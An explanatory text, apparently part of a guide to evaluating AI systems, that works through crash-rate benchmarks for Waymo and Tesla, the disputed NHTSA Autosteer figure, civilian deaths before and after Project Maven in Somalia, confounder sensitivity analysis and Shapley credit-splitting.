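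Data on which firms use AI would help, because exposure scores measure only where AI could matter. AI World summarises a 2025 study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who followed 285,000 American firms and identified AI adopters by their job advertisements for staff to integrate AI. Junior hiring slowed sharply at the adopters from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. Comparing adopters with other firms controls for causes that affect a whole occupation, such as worse-prepared graduates. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a company that already planned to employ fewer juniors may have bought AI for that reason. Researchers also can't rely on employers' explanations, because firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons, as DG Trésor, the French Treasury, notes.

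## When the only comparison is an outside benchmark: self-driving cars

Sometimes an evaluator has no comparison group at all. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis without drivers in several US cities, and it has no similar fleet with people at the wheel. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had, it needs a benchmark, which is a rate worked out from somebody else's data. The usual rate is:

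crashes per million miles = (crashes / miles driven) × 1,000,000

Dividing crashes by miles driven matters because a growing fleet has more crashes even if it drives no worse. If a fleet has 20 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 30 in 20 million the next, it has 50% more crashes, but its rate has fallen from 2 to 1.5 per million miles.

The crashes and miles used to calculate a crash rate must come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million miles for automated vehicles, close to the national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But its incidents come from several jurisdictions and its miles only from California, and it counts near misses that no human driver would report to the police. The paper gives these as reasons for caution.

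The 2.1 is also in the wrong unit, because it counts crashes, while a fleet counts its own crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet as safe as the average driver would have a rate of 3.3, so comparing it with 1.9 would make it look 1.8 times as dangerous as the average driver.

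### How the two sets of miles differ

Waymo's cars and the average human driver cover different miles, and each difference can bias the comparison.

| Difference | Why it matters | What Waymo does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Cars crash less often per mile on freeways | Leaves freeways out of both sides |
| City | The human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix | Uses local police records, weighted by where its cars drive |
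| Time of day | Crash rates are higher late at night | Nothing, because the human mileage data are annual averages |
| Weather | Bad weather can make driving riskier | Compares driving in the same cities, none with much snow |
| Vehicle age | Newer cars have better safety features | Nothing here, but a separate insurance study covers it |
| Reporting | Human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported | Raises the human rate for injuries, but not for airbags or serious injuries |
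| Driver | The human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers | Nothing, because it wants to compare itself with driving as it is |

Here is an example of weighting by location, with invented numbers. Human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. They drive 20% of their miles in the centre, so their citywide rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. Robotaxis drive 70% of their miles in the centre, so their benchmark should be 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 2.8 would match the human citywide rate, but it would have 42% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets.

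### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, most of them in Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million) and Los Angeles (67.1 million). The table gives Waymo's latest crash rates per million miles. The crash counts and approximate 95% ranges are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, treating the benchmark as exact.

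| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Crashes expected at the benchmark | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85) |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85) |

The ranges allow for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The least certain adjustment is for unreported injury crashes, because it uses a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. If 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, the police record 68%, so without the correction the benchmark would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures have no such correction, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it is.

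The reduction varies by type of crash. At the benchmark rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with 93 expected, and cyclists in 9, compared with 65. The reduction was only about half for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. This pattern fits the idea that the software prevents crashes, since software can more easily keep a car from running a red light than from being hit from behind.

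*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) supports this pattern without using mileage. It compares only the mix of crash types, across every company that reports automated-vehicle crashes to the regulator. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share of the total shrinks. In Waymo's injury figures, intersection crashes are 39% of expected crashes (404 / 1,024) and 8% of actual crashes (15 / 183). An error in Waymo's mileage would change all the rates equally, so it could not cause that shift.

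Vehicle age explains little of the gap in insurance claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with the latest generation of human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newer cars had only about 14% fewer property claims than average (1 − 0.12 / 0.14) and 20% fewer injury claims. But the claims concern harm to other people, so they don't measure how well a newer car protects its own occupants.

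### Objections to Waymo's comparison

Robotaxis have no driver to injure and sometimes travel empty, but this can't explain much of the reduction in injuries. Waymo says that the injury figures include everyone involved in a crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The reduction in airbag deployments is as large as the reduction in injuries.

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Tech Brew (2026), argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is riskier than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Nobody has measured equivalent trips, and Waymo acknowledges that no public data exist on crashes and miles for taxis and ride-hailing, or on how many miles people drive drunk. But to match Waymo's injury rate, human drivers on equivalent trips would need a rate 5.6 times lower than the local average (3.77 / 0.67), and sobriety and better hours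 seem unlikely to achieve that. Even if sober drivers had half the average rate, Waymo's would still be 64% lower than theirs.

Empty miles also reduce the advantage per trip. Suppose a robotaxi drives 8 miles to provide a 5-mile ride, and a private car drives only 5. Per million trips, the robotaxis would have 8 × 0.67 = 5.4 injury crashes and the private cars 5 × 3.77 = 18.9, a reduction of 72%. The comparison with private cars does not apply to passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus, whose robotaxi trips add to traffic.

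The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The researchers took self-driving companies' crash reports to the regulator, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified, and 64 of these involved Waymo's driverless cars. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

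The judgement about which crashes people would report is subjective, but only a large error would reverse the result. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles, so for Waymo to have done worse, the researchers would need to have missed more than two reportable crashes for each one they counted.

IIHS's results vary more by city than Waymo's. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a 4% higher rate in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The figures differ partly because IIHS included minor crashes, which Waymo reduces less. An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles also found a bigger reduction in injury crashes (80%) than in police-reported ones (55%). For injury crashes across the four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same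 as Waymo's.

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not miles. Researchers sometimes estimate missing miles from the number of times other drivers hit a car from behind. If one group of cars was hit 200 times and another 100 times, the first presumably drove about twice as far. MITRE (2025) tested this method, called quasi-induced exposure, for driver-assistance systems. It works only if the system doesn't change how often other drivers hit the car. If a robotaxi were hit more often because it brakes more abruptly than people expect, the method would overestimate its miles.

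### How many miles before anything can be said about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for one to be statistically meaningful. The US traffic death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The calculations below use 1.3.

If a fleet has had no deaths, the rule of thumb for rare harms in trials puts the upper limit on its true death rate at 3 divided by the number of miles driven. To rule out a rate of 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs 3 / 1.3 = 2.3 hundred million, or about 230 million miles. With one death, the upper limit is 4.74 divided by the miles, so the fleet needs about 365 million.

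A realistic plan has to allow for some deaths. Let r₀ be the human rate and r₁ the fleet's true rate, both per 100 million miles. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the fleet needs about this many hundred million miles:

(1.96√r₀ + 0.84√r₁)² / (r₀ − r₁)²

| If the fleet's true death rate is | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% lower (0.26) | about 660 million |
| 50% lower (0.65) | about 2 billion |
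| 20% lower (1.04) | about 14 billion |

Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would reach 660 million miles in about two years and 14 billion in about 70 years, though its fleet is growing. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, so a benchmark for city streets would give different distances.

The 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected, make a large reduction in deaths plausible but can't confirm it. Waymo also simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Every simulation began with a crash that human drivers had, so the method can't reveal fatal crashes that only a robotaxi would cause.

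### The 40% fall that depended on missing miles

Incorrect mileage figures can make a system seem to have an effect when it has none, even without an outside benchmark. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, announced that crashes of Tesla cars had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, a system that keeps a car in its lane. NHTSA had compared the same group of cars before and after installation, counting crashes in which an airbag deployed.

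The regulator published neither the crash counts nor the miles. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research firm, sued for the data and received them in November 2018. Its report *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) sorts the cars by how much was known about their mileage.

| Cars | Airbag crashes and miles before Autosteer | Airbag crashes and miles after Autosteer |
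|---|---|---|
| 5,714 with complete mileage | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| 8,881 with a gap around the installation | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| 14,260 with mileage only from some time after it | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| 14,791 with no mileage at installation | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |
| All 43,781, including a few others | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million |

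The last row gives the regulator's result, a 39% fall in the crash rate, from 86 / 64.8 = 1.33 per million miles before Autosteer to 192 / 235.9 = 0.81 after. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes came from cars for which the regulator had counted no earlier miles, which inflated the earlier rate.

For the cars in the second row, whether the rate rose or fell depends on the missing miles. About 59 million miles around the time of installation are missing from their odometer readings, and the regulator left these miles out of both the before and after totals. If they were all driven before Autosteer was installed, the rate rose 61%, from 36 / 81.6 = 0.44 to 0.71. If they were all driven afterward, it fell 77%, from 1.59 to 0.37.

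For the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21. This does not show that Autosteer caused crashes. With only 96 crashes, the approximate 95% range for the increase is 4% to 143%, accounting for chance alone. These cars are 13% of the total and may not resemble the others. Quality Control Systems Corp. also found that cars with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, an odd result that casts doubt on the data. Tesla had also switched on other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, before Autosteer, so some of the pre-Autosteer miles were driven without them. A control group of the same models without the Autosteer package would have helped account for this, but the regulator had not asked Tesla for one.

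The regulator told reporters in 2019 that it was reviewing the reanalysis and would comment as appropriate, according to Autocar Pro's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*. It had already begun calling its own assessment "cursory" the year before.

### How Tesla builds its current figures

Tesla now publishes figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while a human driver watches and takes over when necessary. Its crash rate therefore reflects the software and the driver together. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

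The figures behind a slightly earlier version of the claim show how it works. Electrek gives one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, a ratio of 8. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives a third figure, about 2.2 million miles, for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features such as automatic braking. The ratio of 8 can then be split:

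5.3 / 0.66 = (5.3 / 2.2) × (2.2 / 0.66) = 2.4 × 3.3

The 3.3 separates Teslas without FSD from the average car, so FSD can't have caused it. At most, FSD caused the 2.4.

Tesla says it calculates the US average by taking federal estimates of all miles driven and dividing them by the number of vehicles in crashes that left at least one passenger car needing a tow. For its own cars, it counts mainly crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed. Many cars need a tow after crashes too mild to set off an airbag, so the two figures count different events. The federal data don't separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla splits the US average using the pattern of crashes among its own manually driven cars. It also uses those cars to estimate the US rate of minor collisions.

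Reuters (2026) asked Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, to count airbag crashes for both Teslas and the cars they were compared with. The earlier claim was that Teslas went ten times as far between crashes, and his count reduced that to about three times. The mismatch in crash counting alone had inflated the ratio by a factor about as large as the 3.3 above. Reuters also found that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American car is 12.8. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of it, while the regulator requires a report if the system was on within 30 seconds.

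Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so the worst crashes may be missing from the data. He concludes that the report provides no useful evidence on whether FSD is safe. His criticism of the US average is convincing. The comparison with other Teslas is better evidence, because those cars have the same reporting equipment and similar safety features, but it still leaves out an important confounder.

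Drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. It acknowledges that the figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and should not be read as "causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

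That confounder could have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FSD has no effect on crashes, and that there is 1 crash per 10 million miles in easy conditions and 6 in hard ones. If 5% of the miles with FSD are hard, and 25% of the miles without it, then the crash rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25 with FSD and 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.25 without it, so FSD would look 44% safer.

Tesla's European figures have the same weakness. EVWire (2026) reports no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles with FSD between April and July 2026, and 88 in 266.8 million miles in manually driven Teslas. At the manual rate, we would expect 8.6 collisions with FSD, and the chance of having none would be about 0.02%. Luck therefore doesn't explain the difference, but it could be that FSD drove easier miles.

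Tesla could settle much of this by giving a free FSD trial to a random half of the owners who don't have FSD and comparing all the crashes in the two halves, whether or not FSD was on.

Mismatched events can also make Tesla look worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or once per 57,000 miles, compared with one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver. But companies have to report even very slight robotaxi crashes, while Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact is strong enough for the car's restraint system to register. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. If the same share of Tesla's 14 crashes were that slight, the rate for the rest would be about one per 97,000 miles. The fourfold gap is therefore not a fair measure, though the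 adjusted rate is still more than twice the benchmark.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the regulator asking it to require companies to report miles driven, road types and the method behind any safety claim (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). With those data, outsiders could make these corrections without a lawsuit.

### Checking a benchmark

An evaluator can check any outside benchmark in four steps, recalculating the gap after each one.

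1. **Same cases.** List where, when and for whom the system works, and weight the benchmark to match. Where the data don't allow this, find out how much the benchmark varies between kinds of case. If it varies threefold, as the injury rate does between San Francisco and Phoenix, a twofold gap means little.
2. **Same event.** Check that both sides count the same thing in the same unit. If they don't, recount using an event that both record, such as an airbag deployment.
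3. **Same reporting.** Find out who records the events on each side and which ones they miss. Calculate the result with and without any correction for unreported events. Check that every event in the count has its miles, patients or requests in the total.
4. **Same period.** Compare the dates. Waymo's miles run to June 2026, but its benchmarks come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and the newest federal mileage data that Tesla cites are for 2023. A few years' drift hardly matters to a gap of 82%, but it could account for all of a gap of 10%.

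## Testing a result against hidden factors: Maven in Somalia

Nobody has published a benchmark for how many civilians an air strike in Somalia should be expected to kill, so the only available comparison is with the same campaign before the AI arrived. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published in The Intercept, makes that comparison using Airwars' records. The AI was an early version of Project Maven's image recognition, which picks out people and vehicles in drone video. It arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the article on Airwars' site.

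| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | over 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |

The article's headline is correct about the order of events. Shabibi is more careful about the cause, naming other factors and calling it "nigh impossible" to establish the AI's role from a large sample, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

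### More strikes or deadlier strikes

The 54 extra deaths could have come from more strikes, from more deaths per strike, or from both. A simple calculation separates the two by asking how many people the extra strikes would have killed at the old rate:

more strikes: (153 − 64) × 25/64 = 35 deaths

more deaths per strike: 153 × (79/153 − 25/64) = 19 deaths

An analyst could just as well apply the new rate of deaths per strike to the extra strikes, which gives 89 × 79/153 = 46 deaths from more strikes and 8 from deadlier ones. The two methods differ by 11 deaths, which occurred only because both changes happened. Under either method, most of the increase came from the rise in the number of strikes.

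Maven could have caused more than the smaller part. Its purpose was to find more targets and speed up targeting, so the number of strikes may be a mediator. If Maven caused all the extra strikes and the higher rate, it caused all 54 deaths. If it caused none of the extra strikes, it caused at most 19. If it caused half of them, those strikes would account for about 17 deaths at the old rate.

Deaths per strike is the right measure of whether AI made targeting more careful, but the effect of its introduction on civilians should be measured by total deaths, which can rise even as deaths per strike fall. If Maven had cut deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.25 and also caused the increase to 153 strikes, it would have raised the death toll from 25 to 38.

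Deaths per strike also depend heavily on a few incidents. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* describes an August 2017 strike that reportedly killed seven members of one family. If the 25 earlier deaths include those seven, leaving out that strike lowers the old rate from 0.39 to 18/63 = 0.29 and raises the part of the increase due to deadlier strikes from 19 deaths to 35.

Another strike has the opposite effect. On 6 December 2017 an attack on a vehicle killed five civilians, according to an Amnesty International investigation described by The War Horse, a US military news site. Maven arrived that month, but published accounts don't give the day, so the software may not have been running yet. If the 79 later deaths include these five, moving the strike to the earlier period gives 30/65 = 0.46 deaths per strike in that period and 74/152 = 0.49 in the later one. The number of deaths attributed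 to deadlier strikes then falls to about 4. The estimate ranges from 4 to 35 depending on how an analyst treats one strike, so it is too unstable to support a claim about accuracy.

### Could it be chance?

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase in strikes. The increase of 89 is about six times its standard error of 15 (the square root of 64 + 153). Strikes come in bursts, so the true standard error is larger, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

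The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64 strikes, or 14%) to just over 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153, or 20%). The standard error of that 6-point gap is about 5.4 points, which gives a 95% range from a 4-point fall to a 17-point rise. If the true share had never changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 28% of such comparisons.

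The deaths are no firmer evidence. If each death were an independent event, the 95% range for the ratio of 1.3 would run from 0.8 to 2.1. The real range is wider because one strike can kill a whole family.

### The rules changed first

Shabibi lists three other changes that could have raised the number of strikes or the harm they did:

- President Trump's administration loosened the rules for strikes in 2017.
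- It let officers lower in the chain of command approve them.
- The military came to use private contractors more extensively.

The rule change is the best documented hidden factor. In March 2017 Trump signed a directive that declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, called the new standard "a lesser burden of proof", according to The War Horse. Brian Castner, discussing Amnesty's findings on the American news programme Democracy Now!, said the directive had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties.

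Dated records can test part of these informed opinions. *Appendix A* (2023), prepared for a law article, lists 329 likely American strikes from Airwars' data. It leaves out strikes on groups other than al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda, which leaves 59 strikes in the two years before Maven and 143 in the two years after. Airwars seems to end an incident's code with the letter C when somebody reported civilian harm. If so, there were such reports for 14% of the strikes before Maven and 20% of those after, the same shares as those calculated from Shabibi's figures.

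| Six months beginning | Strikes | With reported civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 14 | 2 |
| June 2016 | 9 | 1 |
| December 2016 (looser rules from the end of March) | 5 | 0 |
| June 2017 | 31 | 5 |
| December 2017 (Maven arrives) | 23 | 6 |
| June 2018 | 32 | 8 |
| December 2018 | 63 | 10 |
| June 2019 | 25 | 4 |

The first jump, from 5 strikes to 31, came before Maven. There were 26 strikes in the 16 months before April 2017, or 1.6 a month. In the next eight months, with looser rules but still no Maven, there were 33, or 4.1 a month. At that pace, there would have been 99 strikes in the two years after Maven arrived, but the list has 143. That leaves 44 extra strikes to be explained by Maven and everything else that changed. A simple comparison with the 59 strikes in the two years before Maven would attribute 84 extra strikes to it.

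Of those 44, 38 fell in the six months from December 2018. Software that took a year to become useful could have caused this, but the number of strikes then dropped back to 25, so any such effect did not last. A burst of fighting would also fit the pattern. The figure of 44 is uncertain because the eight-month baseline is short. Starting the baseline in June 2017, when strikes actually increased, reduces the figure to 19 (143 − 4 × 31).

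Later events also suggest that the number of strikes depends a lot on politics. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) claimed seven strikes in the first 19 days of January 2021. After President Biden took office on the 20th, it claimed none for six months. American troops had also just left Somalia, so the change of president may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, new software isn't needed to explain a large change in the number of strikes.

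### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

The evidence on the share of harmful strikes is thinner, and nobody outside the military can adjust for approval levels or contractors, because there are no public records of either for each strike. A sensitivity analysis works the other way round. It calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce the whole result. The statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simple version in 2017, the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

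E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The share of strikes with reported harm rose by a ratio of about 1.4, so

E = 1.4 + √(1.4 × 0.4) = 1.4 + 0.75 = 2.15

A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole rise if it was 2.15 times as common among the strikes after Maven's arrival as among those before, and also made civilian harm 2.15 times as likely. If one of these ratios is lower, the other has to be higher. For comparison, a risk ratio of 10, roughly what studies have found for smoking and lung cancer, has an E-value of 19.5. Few hidden factors could have effects that large, but many could reach 2.15.

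The formula comes from a limit on how much a confounder can distort a comparison. Let a be how many times as common the factor was after Maven's arrival, and b how many times as likely it made harm. The largest ratio that the factor can create without any effect of Maven is

a × b / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b equal and solving for a ratio of 1.4 gives 2.15.

The rule change can be tested against this limit. The looser rules applied to all 143 strikes after Maven's arrival and to 33 of the 59 before it (56%), so a = 1 / 0.56 = 1.8. Because a is below 2.15, b has to be above it, and the formula gives about 2.8. To explain the whole rise, the looser rules would have had to make a strike about 2.8 times as likely to harm civilians.

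Before April 2017, 3 of 26 strikes had reported civilian harm (12%). Under the looser rules but without Maven, 5 of 33 did (15%), which is 1.3 times the earlier rate. With so few cases, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 5. The looser rules could therefore have increased harm enough to explain the result, but the records give no particular reason to think they did.

The looser rules also need not explain the whole 6-point rise. If they doubled the chance of harm, the share would have risen from 14% to about 18% without Maven. Lower-level approval and heavier use of contractors could easily account for the other 2 points.

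An E-value addresses only confounding. The 95% range for the ratio of 1.4 runs from 0.7 to 2.9, which includes 1, so chance alone could explain the result. A large E-value wouldn't rule out miscounting either.

### False start dates and outcomes the AI could not affect

The helpdesk evaluator tested her projection by pretending that the assistant had arrived earlier than it did. Statisticians call the made-up date a placebo date, after the dummy pill in a drug trial.

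Somalia fails this test. With a false start in June 2017, before the software was there, strikes rise from 5 in the previous six months to 31 in the next six. With the real start in December 2017, they fall from 31 to 23. The share of harmful strikes rises from 12% to 15%, a ratio of 1.3, with a false start in April 2017. It rises by the same ratio, from 15% to 20%, between the eight months after that date and the two years of Maven. The false dates were chosen because the rules changed in the first half of 2017. A fuller test would try every month as a possible start and see whether December 2017 stands out.

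She also checked an outcome that the assistant could not have influenced, which statisticians call a negative control. In Somalia, strikes during a battle are close to a negative control for Maven, because troops under fire already know roughly where the enemy is and don't need software to find a target. *Appendix A* classes 7 strikes before Maven's arrival and 12 after it as clearly aimed at people taking part in the fighting, an increase by a factor of 1.7. All other strikes rose from 52 to 131, a factor of 2.5.

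This suggests that heavier fighting was not the whole explanation, although 7 and 12 are small numbers. The negative control can't separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules, because it helps only against a confounder that would have changed the control itself. President Obama had already allowed strikes to protect American and African troops, so the 2017 directive probably mattered less for battlefield strikes too.

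Another possible confounder is better reporting. Airwars took over monitoring Somalia from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in spring 2019, more than a year after Maven arrived. It spent nine months reviewing cases back to 2007 and found much more locally reported harm than earlier counts had. Reviewing every year in the same way makes the periods before and after Maven arrived more comparable. But researchers can investigate a recent strike more easily than one from 2016, whose witnesses and social media posts may be hard to trace. A good negative control would be civilian harm from attacks by other forces in Somalia, such as Kenya's. If reports of that harm also increased, better monitoring probably explains some of the increase in reported harm from American strikes.

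A campaign that got looser rules at the same time but no Maven would allow a stronger test, by difference-in-differences.

### Does Maven protect civilians?

Palantir, which makes the current Maven software, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The figures from Somalia neither support nor refute this, because even before accounting for confounders, they are compatible with both a fall of about a quarter in the share of harmful strikes and a near tripling.

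Airwars' records do count against a large benefit from the early version of Maven. If Maven had halved the share of strikes that were harmful, the other changes would have had to raise it from 14% to 40% to produce the recorded 20%. The looser rules alone could not have done that, because even if every harmful strike before Maven had happened under them, only about 25% of the strikes under them (14% / 0.56) would have been harmful.

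The product that Palantir sells today could still be better than the software that reached Baledogle in December 2017. Shabibi notes that the Pentagon first worked with Google and that Palantir stepped in after Google left the project in 2018, so the two products are not the same. Officials have reported low accuracy for Maven in some conditions, but those reports may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

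Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an American nonprofit, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that AI could help prevent civilian harm. A system might, for example, notice a person whom a tired analyst missed. That possibility is worth testing, and Shabibi is right that there is no evidence from Somalia that Maven reduced harm. But the same records also provide no good evidence that it increased harm per strike.

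We can judge Maven's effect on the number of strikes more firmly. Maven can't have caused the jump in the second half of 2017, so it did not cause the whole rise from 64 to 153. It may have caused some of the later strikes, and if so, the deaths from those strikes are part of its effect, however carefully the crews aimed.

### Which records would settle it

To go further, an evaluator would need the records described earlier for any AI system, such as whether staff used it, which version they used and what the outcome was. The military would also have to disclose which rules applied to each strike and who approved it.

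She could then compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 14% and 20%, she would need about 610 strikes in each group. *Appendix A* has only 329 in total, so she would have to add strikes from Iraq and Syria, where Maven arrived in the same month. To detect a larger difference, from 20% to 10%, she would need only about 200 strikes in each group.

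Civilian casualties would also need better investigation. The War Horse reports that by mid-2020 AFRICOM had acknowledged killing four civilians in Somalia, while Airwars estimated between 68 and 140. Researchers found that AFRICOM had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. Even with perfect logs of AI use, the comparison would have too few known cases if most harm went unrecorded.

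AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and it has carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The Pentagon still reports to Congress on its reviews of civilian harm. In the latest report, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026). Congress could require this report to state whether AI helped select the target of each strike reviewed. To calculate the rates of civilian harm with and without AI, Congress would also need to know how many strikes of each kind harmed nobody.

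## Dividing credit among causes that work together

Of the 54 extra deaths in Somalia, 11 required both more strikes and deadlier ones, so no one could attribute them to either change alone, even with better records. The same problem arises whenever an organisation introduces an AI system together with training or new rules and the parts strengthen each other's effects. Statisticians call this interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on whether another is present.

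### Does the AI add 5 or 25?

In an invented example, a helpdesk receives 100 requests a week. The table shows how many it resolves under four arrangements.

| | Untrained staff | Trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 50 | 60 |
| With the AI | 55 | 85 |

The AI adds 5 successes if the staff are untrained and 25 if they are trained, perhaps because trained staff notice when its answers are wrong. Training adds 10 successes without the AI and 30 with it. Together they add 35, which is 20 more than the 5 and 10 that they add separately:

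interaction = 85 − 55 − 60 + 50 = 20

Two careful analysts can disagree about the AI's share of the 35. One removes the AI, which lowers the total from 85 to 60, and credits it with 25 of the 35 (71%). By the same method, training gets 30 of the 35 (86%), so the shares add up to 157%. The other analyst adds each part separately to the original helpdesk, which gives the AI 5 (14%) and training 10 (29%), and leaves 57% that neither produces alone. The 71% is useful to a manager who may cancel the AI and keep the training, and the 14% to one who is thinking of buying the AI without the training.

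Whether two causes interact can also depend on whether their effects are measured as differences or ratios. If the helpdesk resolved 50 requests with neither the AI nor training, 60 with the AI alone, 75 with training alone and 90 with both, the AI would add 10 resolved requests for untrained staff and 15 for trained staff, but the increase would be 20% in both cases. For a manager who wants more resolved requests, the difference is the relevant measure.

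### Averaging over both orders

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain among the parts that produced it. Each part gets the average of what it adds when the parts join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | AI adds | Training adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then training | 5 | 30 |
| Training, then AI | 25 | 10 |
| Average | 15 | 20 |

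The Shapley split therefore credits the AI with 15 successes and training with 20, which add up to 35. This is a sensible way to share a bonus of £35,000 between the team that installed the AI and the team that trained the staff, because it pays out the whole bonus and neither team gains or loses by finishing first.

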